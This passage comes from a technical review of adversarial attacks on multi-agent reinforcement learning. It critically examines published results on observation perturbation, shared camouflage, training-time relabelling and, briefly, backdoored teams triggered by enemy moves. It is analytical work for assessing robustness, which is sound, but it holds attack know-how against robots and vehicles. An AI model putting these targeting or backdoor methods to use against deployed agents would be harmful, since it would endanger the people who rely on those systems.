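The adversary could change each number in an agent's perceived state by up to 1.0, a large change given that agents and landmarks in the standard version of these environments start at coordinates between −1 and 1. The random noise came from a bell-shaped distribution cut off at the same limits. Han and colleagues averaged each score over 2,000 test episodes and 10 test runs.

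The baseline policies came from three training methods. In MADDPG, each agent learns with a critic that sees all the agents' observations and actions. M3DDPG is a version of MADDPG that prepares each agent for the worst behaviour of the others. Han and colleagues used MAPPO only in the two fully cooperative tasks.

| Method and task | No attack | Random noise | Trained adversary | Fall under noise, as a share of the fall under the adversary |
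|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, cooperative navigation | −388.59 | −487.67 | −537.56 | 67% |
| M3DDPG, cooperative navigation | −390.94 | −478.96 | −515.85 | 70% |
| MAPPO, cooperative navigation | −381.70 | −523.83 | −572.39 | 75% |
| MADDPG, exchange target | −45.79 | −55.79 | −71.65 | 39% |
| M3DDPG, exchange target | −39.55 | −54.40 | −70.68 | 48% |
| MAPPO, exchange target | −37.62 | −86.51 | −109.26 | 68% |
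| MADDPG, keep-away | −8.80 | −11.21 | −14.72 | 41% |
| M3DDPG, keep-away | −8.54 | −11.28 | −13.51 | 55% |
| MADDPG, physical deception | 3.03 | 1.24 | −0.95 | 45% |
| M3DDPG, physical deception | 2.12 | 1.30 | −0.70 | 29% |

The trained adversary did more harm than the noise in every row, but the margin varied a lot. Noise alone caused at least two-thirds of the fall in reward in cooperative navigation, but less than half in physical deception.

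Han and colleagues trained a network for each agent and another for its adversary, along with a critic that estimated the value of joint actions in the true state. They adjusted the agents' networks to raise this estimate and the adversaries' networks to lower it. They trained the critic with the adversaries active, so its estimates accounted for later attacks, which a critic trained on normal play would miss. Han and colleagues note that their training method may not converge.

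The adversary did not learn against the baseline policies, but how the baselines themselves were trained is less clear. Han and colleagues write that they used the finished adversary "to train and test" the baseline methods, and they report training scores for baselines that learned under noise and under the adversary. The three scores in each row may therefore belong to three different policies: one trained without interference, one with noise and one with the adversary.

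If so, the difference between −388.59 and −537.56 is not the loss of a single policy under attack. A policy trained with an adversary may have adapted to it, so a team trained without one might lose more. The same doubt applies to the losses under "Measuring the reward lost", which were calculated from the exchange-target scores by treating each row as one policy. The paper also gives two different lengths for training, 100,000 episodes in the main text and 10,000 in the table of settings.

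MADDPG's scores in cooperative navigation under noise and under the adversary differ by 50 points, and each has a reported spread of 72.28. If this spread is the variation between episodes, 2,000 episodes are plenty to establish the difference. If it is the variation between the 10 runs, the difference is only about one and a half standard errors and could be chance.

### Attacks by observers and blind attackers

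In August 2025, Andam and colleagues tested their attacks on 22 tasks: 10 in the foraging game, 6 in the robot warehouse and 6 in StarCraft. Most of the victims were trained with MAPPO. The comparison included the white-box attack, an attack on an imitation of the policy, and five types of random noise. For the noise, they reported the most damaging type at each budget. They ran 50 episodes per setting and averaged the middle half of the returns so that a few extreme episodes couldn't distort the result.

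In 6 of the 10 foraging tasks, at least one of the two low-knowledge attacks matched or beat the imitation attack, which also uses the agents' actions. Misalign beat the imitation attack at many budgets in every StarCraft task except protoss_5_vs_5, and came close to the white-box attack in two of them. The Hadamard attack consistently did more harm than noise in the foraging and warehouse tasks, but did not reliably do so in three StarCraft tasks.

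Part of the reason may be that the Hadamard attack leaves some numbers in each observation unchanged. In 10m_vs_11m, one of those three tasks, it alters only 64 of the 105 numbers, while the noise can alter all of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the smaller foraging tasks the attack alters just 8 of 15 numbers and still works well.

Andam and colleagues also measured how much longer the foraging agents took under the Misalign attack. At an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, the increase ranged from 4% to 189%. Four of the tasks have both an ordinary and a strictly cooperative version, and the increase was larger in the strict version of all four, for example 152% against 44% on one of the 8 × 8 grids. False perceptions seem to delay agents more when the task requires all of them to cooperate.

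### One agent strongly or all agents weakly

An attacker with a limited budget might falsify one agent's observations heavily or every agent's slightly. If each victim's loss were proportional to its error and the losses added up, ten agents with an error of 0.1 each would lose five times as much in total as one agent with an error of 0.2.

This can reverse if small errors leave every agent's choice unchanged while a larger error makes one agent choose wrongly. It can also reverse if the task needs every agent, because the team can then lose all its reward when one fails. Large teams with spare members should lose less reward when one agent fails.

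The results of *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (November 2025) fit this picture. The paper compares its attack on one chosen agent per step with random noise on all agents, for teams trained with a standard method called QMIX. Both attacks take place at every step:

| Task | No attack | One chosen agent | Noise on all agents | Size of error, one / all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
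| StarCraft, 1c3s5z (9 agents) | 20 | 9.02 | 9.36 | 0.14 / 0.35 |
| StarCraft, 8m (8 agents) | 20 | 9.57 | 11.08 | 0.12 / 0.33 |
| StarCraft, bane_vs_bane (24 agents) | 20 | 13.21 | 12.25 | 0.16 / 0.37 |
| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m (27 agents) | 19.24 | 13.87 | 13.19 | 0.19 / 0.39 |
| Football, counterattack | 5.21 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.12 / 0.32 |
| Football, 3 against 1 | 5.43 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.10 / 0.31 |
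| Particles, spread | −546.99 | −1059.49 | −1056.90 | 0.13 / 0.32 |
| Particles, reference | −9.72 | −38.80 | −37.71 | 0.14 / 0.40 |

Attacking one agent reduced reward more than noise on all agents did in six of the eight tasks, although the attack's errors were less than half as large. The noise did more harm in the other two, the only tasks with more than 20 agents. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 2.59 points in the spread task, which is about half a percent of the loss.

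The table shows that good targeting can make up for having fewer victims and smaller errors. It doesn't show that concentrating an attack on one agent is better, because the attack on the whole team was untargeted. The single victim could also change from step to step, so the attacker may have deceived many agents over an episode.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025) has a design better suited to the question. It tests random noise, MAD and a learned adversary, applying each to all agents at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and to one agent at $\epsilon = 0.2$. The tests cover 18 tasks in robotic hands, quadrotors, traffic control and power grids, with three training methods. However, the published analysis covers how well robustness to one attack predicts robustness to another, and does not compare the reward lost when all agents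 are attacked with the reward lost when only one is.

For a fixed error size, attacking more agents usually does more harm. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), noise on one, two and three of the six agents reduced the reward of a team trained with HASAC-Lag by about 1%, 3% and 8%. The loss grew less regularly with other training methods. Andam and colleagues report that Misalign remained strong as long as it targeted at least half the agents.

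The choice of victims can matter as much as their number. Andam and colleagues compared Hadamard attacks on randomly chosen agents with attacks on the agents whose observations were easiest to predict from their teammates' observations. Attacking the most predictable agents removed, on average, 11.5 percentage points more of the unattacked return than attacking random ones in the foraging tasks, and about 6 points more in the warehouse and StarCraft tasks. In one foraging task with two victims out of three agents, it removed 58 points more. In the StarCraft task 10m_vs_11m with seven victims, it removed 14 points more than random choice at the smallest budget, but slightly less at the two larger budgets.

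So neither strategy reduces a team's reward more in general. To find out which does for a particular team, an assessor would have to run the same targeted attack with each strategy, under the same limit on total error, and retrain any learned adversary each time.

### Whether rankings carry over between tasks

In all eight tasks of *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, three attacks ranked in the same order. The attack that learns whom to deceive did the most harm, followed by AMCA, which picks important agents by an evolutionary search, and then the method of Lin and colleagues, which always deceives the same agent. AMCA may have done more harm than Lin's method partly because its errors were larger, 0.25 against 0.19 in the first StarCraft task. Error size can't explain why the top attack did the most harm, because its errors were the smallest of the three.

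Other rankings change with the task. Noise on all agents went from second place to first in the two largest teams. In the warehouse, the Hadamard attack was slightly more effective than Misalign when robots could see only a 3 × 3 patch. Misalign became more effective as the robots saw more, because their observations then overlapped and were easier to predict from each other. In the hand task, MAD and noise both left more than 90% of the reward intact. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that in another task, where six agents control a running robot, the same two attacks often made the reward collapse as the number of victims grew.

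The same method can give very different results in different experiments. Lin and colleagues cut a StarCraft team's reward from 20 to 9.4 in their own tests. In the November 2025 comparison, their method left the reward between 13.68 and 16.78 in the four StarCraft tasks. The two sets of experiments used different victims and settings, so the later result is not evidence that the original was wrong.

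The ranking of the victims can also change with the number of agents. Under Han and colleagues' adversary, MAPPO scored lowest of the three baselines in cooperative navigation with three agents but highest with six (−3,121.90, against −3,405.27 for MADDPG and −3,452.22 for M3DDPG).

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* concludes that robustness to attacks on one agent and robustness to attacks on all agents are uncorrelated. Its test supports the weaker claim that robustness to one attack predicts robustness to another less well when the attacks target different numbers of agents. The evidence for even this weaker claim is thin. The reported statistic, $F(1,142) = 4.36$, implies 144 correlations, but the 12 attack settings form only 66 different pairs. The analysis therefore seems to count each pair at least twice, which makes the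 result look more certain than it is.

An assessor can't safely pick a single attack from a published ranking. Full-strength noise on every agent is a good first attack to try. It needs no training or access to the policy, and noise on every agent beat a carefully trained attack in two of eight tasks.

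## When all agents see the same false appearance

Most of the attacks described so far give each victim its own false observation, so the attacker needs access to every victim's sensors or data link. An attacker could instead change something that all the victims look at. If someone swaps the label on a warehouse shelf, every robot that reads the label makes the same mistake. This is the camouflage attack of Lu and colleagues. They argue that it does about as much damage as a free perception attack, which can show each victim a different false state.

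### From true status to perceived state

In their model, an object has a true status $X$ and an appearance $Y$. Without an attack the two are equal. The attackers choose a camouflage function $g$ that changes the appearance, and each agent $i$ has an observation function $h_i$ that turns the appearance into a perceived state:

$$X \;\longrightarrow\; Y = g(X) \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{s}^i = h_i(Y).$$

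In the shelf example, $X$ is the contents, $Y$ is what the label shows, and $h_i$ represents robot $i$'s camera and software. The function $h_i$ can be random to allow for noise. Rewards and transitions still depend on $X$, so this is a perception attack like the others.

If all the agents have the same $h$ and no noise, the same appearance gives them all the same reading. If their observation functions differ, their errors may differ too, but the errors stay correlated because they all come from the same $Y$. A camouflage attacker can therefore produce only the combinations of false states that some single appearance would cause. The admissible sets of Han and colleagues can't express this restriction because they limit each victim separately, so the adversary may combine any admissible false state for robot 1 with any admissible false state for robot 2.

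When every victim sees the same false appearance, the attacker also avoids the exponential growth in joint false states. With 100 possible appearances, the attacker has 100 options to compare in each true state, however many victims there are.

### Whether one disguise can fool everyone

Camouflage is arguably more feasible, mainly because it requires less access and less effort. The attackers only have to alter things they control, possibly including themselves. Lu and colleagues give the example of a stealth aircraft, which flies without showing up on ordinary radar. A disguise also takes the same effort whether two robots see it or two hundred, whereas in the 2023 model of Lu and colleagues, each victim requires separate effort.

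Research on real perception systems supports part of this case. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) designed a road marking that looks like a solid object from a particular distance and camera height. They tuned it on one object detector and tested it on four others in a driving simulator. It fooled all four, but between 3 and 9 metres it achieved 71% of the maximum possible success against the most vulnerable detector and only 27% against the least vulnerable. Because the marking works only from the right viewpoint, a truck and a car might not detect the same thing.

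Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* that camouflage patterns often become much less effective against a detector whose design the attacker doesn't know. They optimised one pattern against several detectors at once, which made it work better on unfamiliar ones. A fleet of identical robots would be an easier target than a mixed fleet, since the attacker would have to fool only one detector.

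*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly remember a traffic sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, because one correct reading defeats the attack.

Agents that encounter the same object don't always perceive it the same way, and an attacker can even design an object to make them disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, studied vehicles that share what they sense. One of their objects is a hollow structure of parallel panels that lets laser pulses through from one direction and reflects them from another, so the chosen victim misses it while nearby vehicles detect it. The vehicles' defence treats disagreement as a sign of tampering, and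 it wrongly flagged the victim in up to 88% of test scenarios. The experiment also suggests that ordinary camouflage has an advantage for an attacker, because a defence that looks for disagreement won't detect a mistake that every vehicle makes.

### What the attacker loses by deceiving everyone alike

Lu and colleagues compare the two attacks with a short lemma about minimising a sum. Let $f_i(x)$ be the reward victim $i$ earns when it perceives $x$, and let $x_i^*$ be the perception that hurts victim $i$ most. A free attacker shows each victim its own $x_i^*$, while the restricted attacker has to show everyone the same $x$. The totals they leave are

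$$T_{\text{free}} = \sum_i f_i(x_i^*), \qquad T_{\text{same}} = \min_x \sum_i f_i(x).$$

Now pick one victim $j$ and show everybody $x_j^*$. The other victims may earn more than they would under their own worst perceptions. Suppose that they earn at most $C_j$ more in total:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \big[f_i(x_j^*) - f_i(x_i^*)\big] \le C_j.$$

The lemma states that

$$T_{\text{free}} \;\le\; T_{\text{same}} \;\le\; T_{\text{free}} + \min_j C_j.$$

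The proof takes four steps:

1. A free attacker could choose to show everyone the same thing, so the restricted attacker can't do better. This gives $T_{\text{free}} \le T_{\text{same}}$.
2. Showing everyone $x_j^*$ is one of the restricted attacker's options. Its best option leaves no more reward than this one, so $T_{\text{same}} \le \sum_i f_i(x_j^*)$.
3. Subtracting $T_{\text{free}}$ from both sides leaves the sum of $f_i(x_j^*) - f_i(x_i^*)$ over all victims. Victim $j$'s own term is zero, and the others add up to at most $C_j$.
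4. This holds for every $j$, so it holds for the $j$ with the smallest $C_j$.

The theorem applies this to one time step of the game. Each $f_i$ becomes victim $i$'s expected reward in that step, given its true state. Let $C_{ij}$ be the most that victim $i$ can gain from being shown victim $j$'s worst false state instead of its own, whatever true states the two are in. Then the total rewards under the best camouflage attack and the best free attack satisfy

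$$R_{\text{free}} \;\le\; R_{\text{cam}} \;\le\; R_{\text{free}} + \min_j \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}.$$

### How much the theorem guarantees

The left-hand inequality holds over any number of steps and for any kind of team, because a free attacker can always copy a camouflage attack. The claim that camouflage is nearly as harmful as a free attack rests on the right-hand inequality, which depends on several assumptions.

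Lu and colleagues assume that the victims work independently and have the same rewards, movements, policy and observation function. The proof also holds for victims that differ, since the functions $f_i$ can be different, but it does need independence. Otherwise victim $i$'s reward would depend on what the other victims perceive, and the total wouldn't split into separate functions.

Suppose two robots earn 10 points if they meet in either of two bays, and they use a lamp's colour to choose which one. Camouflage changes the colour that both robots see, so they both go to the other bay and still earn 10 points. A free attack can make just one robot see the wrong colour, so they go to different bays and earn nothing.

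Success in cooperative tasks often depends partly on agents making the same choice. Andam and colleagues point out that StarCraft agents often win by all firing at the weakest enemy. If each agent perceives a different enemy as the weakest, they spread their fire, whereas if they all pick the same wrong enemy, they still concentrate it. The attacks that Andam and colleagues designed to create disagreement are therefore hard to imitate by showing every agent the same false appearance.

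The theorem also describes the constant $C_{ij}$ as small without proof. It is not small on the ring of three locations, where two victims move independently. The worst false perception for a victim at location 1 is location 2. Given the same perception, a victim at location 2 would see the truth and would earn 9.38 points in the last step instead of 0.20. The constant is therefore 9.18, about half of what the two victims earn together without an attack.

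The allowance grows with the number of victims, since the sum has one term for every victim except $j$. The argument can be repeated backwards through the game by including future rewards in each $f_i$, but each step adds another constant to the bound, so the allowance also grows with the number of steps.

### Two meanings of "the same" on the ring

The theorem requires all victims to perceive the same false state. In their ring experiment, however, Lu and colleagues camouflage the ring's orientation so that it appears turned by one or two steps. The victims' common error is therefore the same shift, and victims at different locations still perceive different locations.

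The last step of the game shows the difference. Take one victim at location 0 and one at location 1. Their expected rewards, from the table worked out earlier for the ring, are:

- Under a free attack, the first perceives location 1 and earns 2.92 points, while the second perceives location 2 and earns 1.80. The total is 4.72.
- If both have to perceive the same location, the total is 10.68 for location 0, 10.92 for location 1 and 5.36 for location 2. The attacker's best result is 5.36.
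- If the ring appears turned by one step, the first victim perceives location 1 and the second perceives location 2. This is exactly what the free attacker would choose, so the total is again 4.72.

The result is different for other pairs of locations:

| Victims at | No attack | Free attack | One common false state | Common rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 16.68 | 4.72 | 5.36 | 4.72 |
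| 0 and 2 | 18.06 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 3.72 |
| 1 and 2 | 17.38 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 2.20 |

Neither kind of camouflage is always more harmful. A common false state does as much damage as a free attack when the victims are at locations 0 and 2, because perceiving location 1 hurts both victims most. The largest gap in the table is 0.80 points, far below the 9.18 the theorem allows.

The lemma is much more informative if $x$ stands for a rotation instead of a perceived location. A rotation by one or two steps never shows an agent the true location, so the attacker loses at most 0.64 points by using one victim's worst rotation on the other victim. This version covers the ring experiment by Lu and colleagues, at least for the last step, while the theorem as they state it does not.

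The distinction matters more as the number of victims grows. If a large group of victims is spread evenly over the ring, a third of them perceive the truth whatever single location the attacker shows them. The best common false state then leaves the group with 43% of its unattacked reward in the last step, compared with 21% for a common rotation and 19% for a free attack. An assessor should therefore state exactly what the victims' errors have in common under a given disguise.

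### Results on the ring and the chessboards

Lu and colleagues ran the two attacks for five steps in three settings. On the 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 chessboards, the victims move one square at a time and earn 5 points for entering an ordinary square, 10 for one special square, and 1 for a square with an attacker on it. The attackers don't move but can appear to be elsewhere. The smaller board has two victims and one attacker, and the larger has three victims and two attackers.

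| Setting | Reward kept under camouflage | Reward kept under free attack | Camouflage damage as a share of free-attack damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, 2 victims | 34.4% | 33.1% | 98% |
| 2 × 2 board, 2 victims | 47.3% | 43.6% | 93% |
| 3 × 3 board, 3 victims | 39.0% | 16.7% | 73% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the free attack leaves less reward than camouflage, "but not significantly". This is fair for the ring and the 2 × 2 board, but on the 3 × 3 board the victims kept more than twice as much reward under camouflage. The free attack also came close to the lowest reward possible on that board. This minimum is 1 point per step, about 13% of the 7.5 points that a victim that sees correctly can average by moving back and forth between the special square and a neighbouring one.

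The larger gap may come from the number of victims. Two disguised attackers have to mislead three victims who may be in different places, and an apparent position that lures one victim into a trap may steer another away from it. But this board also has more squares and attackers than the 2 × 2 board, so the experiments don't isolate the cause. The gap is consistent with the theorem, because rewards between 1 and 10 allow constants as large as 9 for each pair of victims.

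The ring is a weak test of the claim that the attacks are comparable, because almost any mistake there sharply reduces the reward. In the last step, showing each victim a random wrong location leaves 22% of the reward, barely more than the 19% left by the best free attack. If random errors reduce the reward nearly as much as ideal ones, camouflage will too. Lu and colleagues don't report a random control for any of the three settings.

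The ring's 33.1% is also well above the 16% calculated earlier from the published reward table. Camouflage should also leave less reward than reported, because making the ring appear turned by one step throughout the game reduces the reward to 21%, and the best camouflage attack leaves at most that much. The experiment may have used different rewards or rules from those in the paper. Under the published table, the two attacks differ by at most about 5 percentage points, so the conclusion that they are close on the ring still holds.

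The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Lu and colleagues make. Camouflage can rival a free attack when the victims are few and independent. Two of the three settings have no more than two victims, and the result from the third, which has more, suggests that camouflage is weaker than a free attack there.

### Camouflage on a budget

Lu and colleagues also limited the attackers on the 3 × 3 board to a shared budget, refilled at every step. Making an attacker appear to be somewhere else takes about as many units as the distance between its real and apparent positions, counted in rows plus columns. If the attackers use fewer units, the disguise works only some of the time. For example, using 1 unit to make an attacker appear two squares away succeeds about half the time.

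The tested budgets were 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The victims' reward fell as the budget rose, until at 6 the attack did as much damage as one with no limit. This is because the board is small. One attacker stands in the centre, at most 2 squares from any other position, and the other stands in the middle of an edge, at most 3 squares from any other position. A budget slightly above 5 is therefore enough to produce any pair of disguises with certainty, and raising it to 12 has no further effect.

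In this model, camouflage takes the same effort however many agents it deceives. This should be its clearest advantage over a free attack, and the percentages for unlimited attacks don't reflect it. An attacker who can tamper with only one of three robots might do better to disguise one object that all three can see, even though an unlimited free attack would harm the victims more.

### Camouflage against a Nash equilibrium

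The last example drops the assumption that the victims are independent. Two agents share a state, either 0 or 1, and each chooses action 0 or 1. They have separate rewards and play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own. Lu and colleagues look at the final step, where there is no future reward left, so the Q-value of a pair of actions should equal its expected reward. For agent 2 in state 0, the printed numbers disagree:

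| Actions of agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1's reward and Q-value | Agent 2's reward | Agent 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | −5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When Lu and colleagues use the Q-values, the equilibrium is (1, 0) in state 0, where the agents earn 2 points in total, and (0, 0) in state 1, where they earn 3. If a camouflage attack swaps the appearance of the two states, the agents play each equilibrium in the wrong state. The total falls from 2 to 0 in state 0 and from 3 to 1 in state 1. A free attack can't reduce either total further.

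With the printed rewards, (1, 0) is not an equilibrium in state 0, because agent 2 would earn 0.75 instead of −1 by switching to action 1. The only equilibrium without random choices is (0, 1), with a total of −1. Swapping the states then leaves the total in state 0 unchanged and reduces the total in state 1 from 3 to 2. The error therefore changes the size of the loss considerably, but a free attack still does no more harm than camouflage.

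The two attacks tie because only one agent can be misled in either version of the example. With the Q-values, agent 2 chooses action 0 in both states, so what it perceives makes no difference. With the printed rewards, the same is true of agent 1. Deceiving both agents alike therefore works as well as deceiving only the one that can be misled. The example shows that camouflage can harm agents at an equilibrium, but it can't show how camouflage compares with a free attack when both agents respond to what they see, as the robots with the lamp do.

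## False states during training

The agents considered so far learned their policies from true perceptions. An attacker could instead falsify what agents perceive during training and stop when training ends. The agents would then perceive every state correctly but still lose reward, because they learned the wrong policy.

Suppose an attacker swaps the labels of a charging bay and an empty bay while a robot trains. Each time the robot parks in the charging bay, it records that its battery filled up in the empty one. After the attack ends, the robot identifies the bays correctly, but it drives to the empty bay when its battery is low.

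To measure the loss, an assessor has to train one policy with the attack and one without it, then compare how they perform on true perceptions. With neural networks, this takes several training runs of each kind.

### What a learner records under a false label

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) examines Q-learning when the agent can't tell some states apart. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by trial and error. If several true states share a label, the algorithm settles on values based on an average of their rewards and transitions, weighted by how often each state occurs behind that label during training. The result therefore depends partly on how the agent explores.

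The average can be a very poor basis for choosing actions. In one of their examples, two states share a label, and the right action in each is the wrong one in the other. The right action earns 1 point and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one loses 1 point and leaves the agent where it is. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that can distinguish the states has a value of 100. An agent that always takes the same action at best earns 1 point and then loses 1 point at every later step, for a value of −98. Choosing between the actions at random with equal probability at every step would give an expected value of 0.

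### One false step in every episode

Lu and colleagues analyse two training-time attacks in their 2025 camouflage paper. The one-time attack falsifies perceptions only at step $t^*$. The name is slightly misleading, because the agents learn from many episodes and the formulas assume an attack at step $t^*$ of every one. An attack in only one episode would have a negligible effect on the average across episodes.

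During training, the agents choose their actions at random and learn separate rewards and transitions for each step. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that an agent is in true state $s$ at step $t^*$, and $\chi(\hat{s} \mid s)$ the probability that it then perceives $\hat{s}$. If the agent perceives $\hat{s}$, the probability that it is really in $s$ is

$$w(s \mid \hat{s}) = \frac{\chi(\hat{s} \mid s)\, p(s)}{\sum_{u} \chi(\hat{s} \mid u)\, p(u)}.$$

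The attack distorts the agent's model in three places. On the way into the attacked step, the agent knows which state $s^-$ it came from but mistakes the state it has reached:

$$P^d(\hat{s} \mid s^-, a) = \sum_s P(s \mid s^-, a)\, \chi(\hat{s} \mid s).$$

On the way out, it sees correctly where it ends up but is wrong about where it started:

$$P^d(s' \mid \hat{s}, a) = \sum_s w(s \mid \hat{s})\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

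It also credits the reward to the wrong state, so the reward it learns is a weighted average over the true ones:

$$R^d(\hat{s}, a) = \sum_s w(s \mid \hat{s})\, R(s, a).$$

The agent then computes its policy backwards from the last step, as the attackers did on the ring, but with this false model and with the aim of maximising reward. Its model of the steps after $t^*$ is correct, so its decisions there are too. At $t^*$ it chooses the action with the highest value of

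$$\sum_s w(s \mid \hat{s})\, Q^*(s, a),$$

where $Q^*$ is the true Q-value of acting optimally afterwards. This would be the best choice for an agent that perceived $\hat{s}$ while the attack was still going on. Once the attack has ended, an agent that perceives $\hat{s}$ really is in $\hat{s}$, a state that may have had no weight in the average at all. Decisions before $t^*$ can also go wrong, since the agent plans them around false values at $t^*$.

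In the experiment, two agents move around a ring of three locations for seven steps, and the attack happens at step 3. The paper gives one example of the attack's probabilities, in which the agents never perceive their true location. An agent that perceives location 0 is actually at location 1 about 69% of the time and at location 2 about 31% of the time. Staying put earns agent 1 an average of 10 points at location 1 and 40 at location 2, so it learns to expect about 19 points for staying at location 0, when the true figure is 1.

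Working through the printed rewards and transitions gives these choices at step 3:

| True location | Agent 1, best action | Agent 1, learned action | Agent 2, best action | Agent 2, learned action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | Stay | Right | Left |
| 1 | Right | Stay | Left | Left |
| 2 | Stay | Left (almost tied with right) | Left | Right |

Five of the six learned actions are wrong. The choices at every other step remain correct.

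Lu and colleagues report that the agents' total expected reward from joint state (0,0) fell by about 28.5%, and that a single agent gave a similar result. They chose the attack's probabilities at random, so a carefully designed attack might do more harm. The 28.5% is hard to reconcile with the printed tables. Over all seven steps, a correctly trained pair starting at (0,0) has an expected reward of about 387 points. The learned actions in the table reduce this by 12%, or by 17% if agent 1's near-tie goes the other way. Even the worst possible actions at step 3 would reduce it by only about 20%. The 28.5% may therefore describe only the last few steps, when less reward remains, or the experiment may have used different numbers.

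The experiment also draws the two agents' false locations independently, using the same probabilities for both. The agents can therefore see the ring turned in different ways at the same moment, which couldn't happen if the ring were really disguised and both agents looked at it in the same way. This hardly matters here, since the agents move and earn rewards independently.

Learning a separate model for each step makes these agents unusually vulnerable to a one-time attack. An agent that used one model for all seven steps would mix the false records with true ones from the other six and might well keep the right policy.

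### Consistent relabelling

The permutation attack falsifies every step, but always in the same way. The attackers pick a one-to-one relabelling $\sigma$ and show $\sigma(s)$ whenever the true state is $s$. The agent then learns the true rewards and transitions under the wrong names. As the earlier result on one-to-one relabelling implies, its best policy is the correct policy under the same wrong names:

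$$\pi^d(\sigma(s)) = \pi^*(s).$$

While the relabelling lasts, an agent in true state $s$ perceives $\sigma(s)$ and takes the action $\pi^*(s)$, so it loses nothing. Once the attackers stop, it perceives $s$ and takes the action

$$\pi^d(s) = \pi^*(\sigma^{-1}(s)).$$

This is exactly what a correctly trained agent would do if an attacker showed it $\sigma^{-1}(s)$ at test time. The two therefore lose the same amount of reward (provided that ties between equally good actions are broken in the same way):

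| Labels during training | Labels during use | Action in true state $s$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | $\pi^*(s)$ | None |
| Relabelled by $\sigma$ | Relabelled by $\sigma$ | $\pi^*(s)$ | None |
| True | Relabelled by $\sigma$ | $\pi^*(\sigma(s))$ | That of a test-time attack with $\sigma$ |
| Relabelled by $\sigma$ | True | $\pi^*(\sigma^{-1}(s))$ | That of a test-time attack with $\sigma^{-1}$ |

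Swapping two states is its own inverse, so it does the same harm in training as in testing. The inverse of rotating the ring by one location is rotating it the other way, so the harm can differ. With the ring rewards used in earlier sections, showing a correctly trained victim the next location up leaves 21% of its reward in the last step, averaged over the three locations. Training the victim under that rotation and then removing it leaves 22%. If the attackers can use any relabelling, the worst one for training does exactly as much harm as the worst one for testing, because the inverse of any relabelling is also a relabelling.

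When agents learn separate policies, an attacker can relabel each agent's states differently without reducing reward, as long as each relabelling stays fixed. But if robots pool their experience to train one shared policy and the attacker relabels only robot 1's states, the same label can mean one place in robot 1's records and another in everyone else's. The shared policy then learns from an average of the two, as in the example of Singh and colleagues, and the team may lose reward even while the relabelling continues.

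A victim that knows the relabelling can repair its policy without retraining by applying $\sigma$ to everything it perceives. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* tries to prevent this by drawing the relabelling at random before training. With $S$ states there are $S!$ possible relabellings, or about 3.6 million for ten states. The victim may know how the attacker draws the relabelling, but it doesn't know which one was drawn.

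The paper proves a lower bound on the expected loss for a single agent. It assumes that each game the victim might be in has its own optimal policy, and that any other policy loses more than $\epsilon$ in at least one state. The expected loss, taken at the worst state, is then at least

$$\epsilon\, P_e,$$

where $P_e$ is the probability that the victim's best guess about the true game is wrong. If two games are equally likely and training reveals nothing about which is real, $P_e$ is 1/2 and the loss is at least $\epsilon/2$.

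The attack is "invincible" only against victims with no other way to identify the true game. If a warehouse owner knows that only aisle 3 has a charger, the owner can find the label under which batteries fill up and infer that it means aisle 3. A robot that keeps learning after the attack could also discover its mistake, but the bound applies to a policy chosen from the attacked training alone.

### Believed values and lost reward

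For the permutation attack, Lu and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between true and perceived values. Let $V^{d,*}$ be the values that the victim would believe after perfect learning, and $V^d_n$ its estimate after $n$ rounds of value iteration. Then

$$\|V^* - V^d_n\|_\infty \le \|V^* - V^{d,*}\|_\infty + \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\|V^d_1 - V^d_0\|_\infty.$$

The last term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, which leaves the distance between the true values and the same values under the wrong labels. This distance shows how wrong the agent is about what a state is worth. It does not bound the lost reward, which depends on what the agent does in that state.

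The distance between the perceived and true values can differ as much as possible from the reward lost, in either direction. In the two-state game of Han and colleagues, both states have a value of 100. Swapping their labels during training leaves the perceived values correct, so the distance is 0, but the team loses all 100 points when the swap ends. In another example, a robot earns 10 points per step in one room and nothing in another, can't move between them, and should press the same button in both. Swapping the rooms during training makes its perceived values wrong by 1,000 points at $\gamma = 0.99$, but it still presses the right button and loses nothing.

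An assessor has to test the learned policy in the true game to find the loss. Lu and colleagues use values measured this way to compare camouflage with free perception attacks during training. Their theorems for this comparison use the same lemma as the test-time comparison and also don't determine how large the constants are.

### Backdoors in teams

A policy trained on false labels fails as soon as the labels are correct again, so an ordinary test will reveal the problem. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains an agent to act normally until a trigger appears, and harmfully after that. An assessor therefore needs to measure the reward of a clean team, of the backdoored team without the trigger, and of the backdoored team with it.

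Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *BLAST*, report all three for StarCraft teams in which only one agent has a backdoor. The trigger is a sequence of moves that an enemy unit makes near that agent over four or five steps. The table shows part of their results, for MAPPO and for VDN, a method that treats the team's value as the sum of one value per agent:

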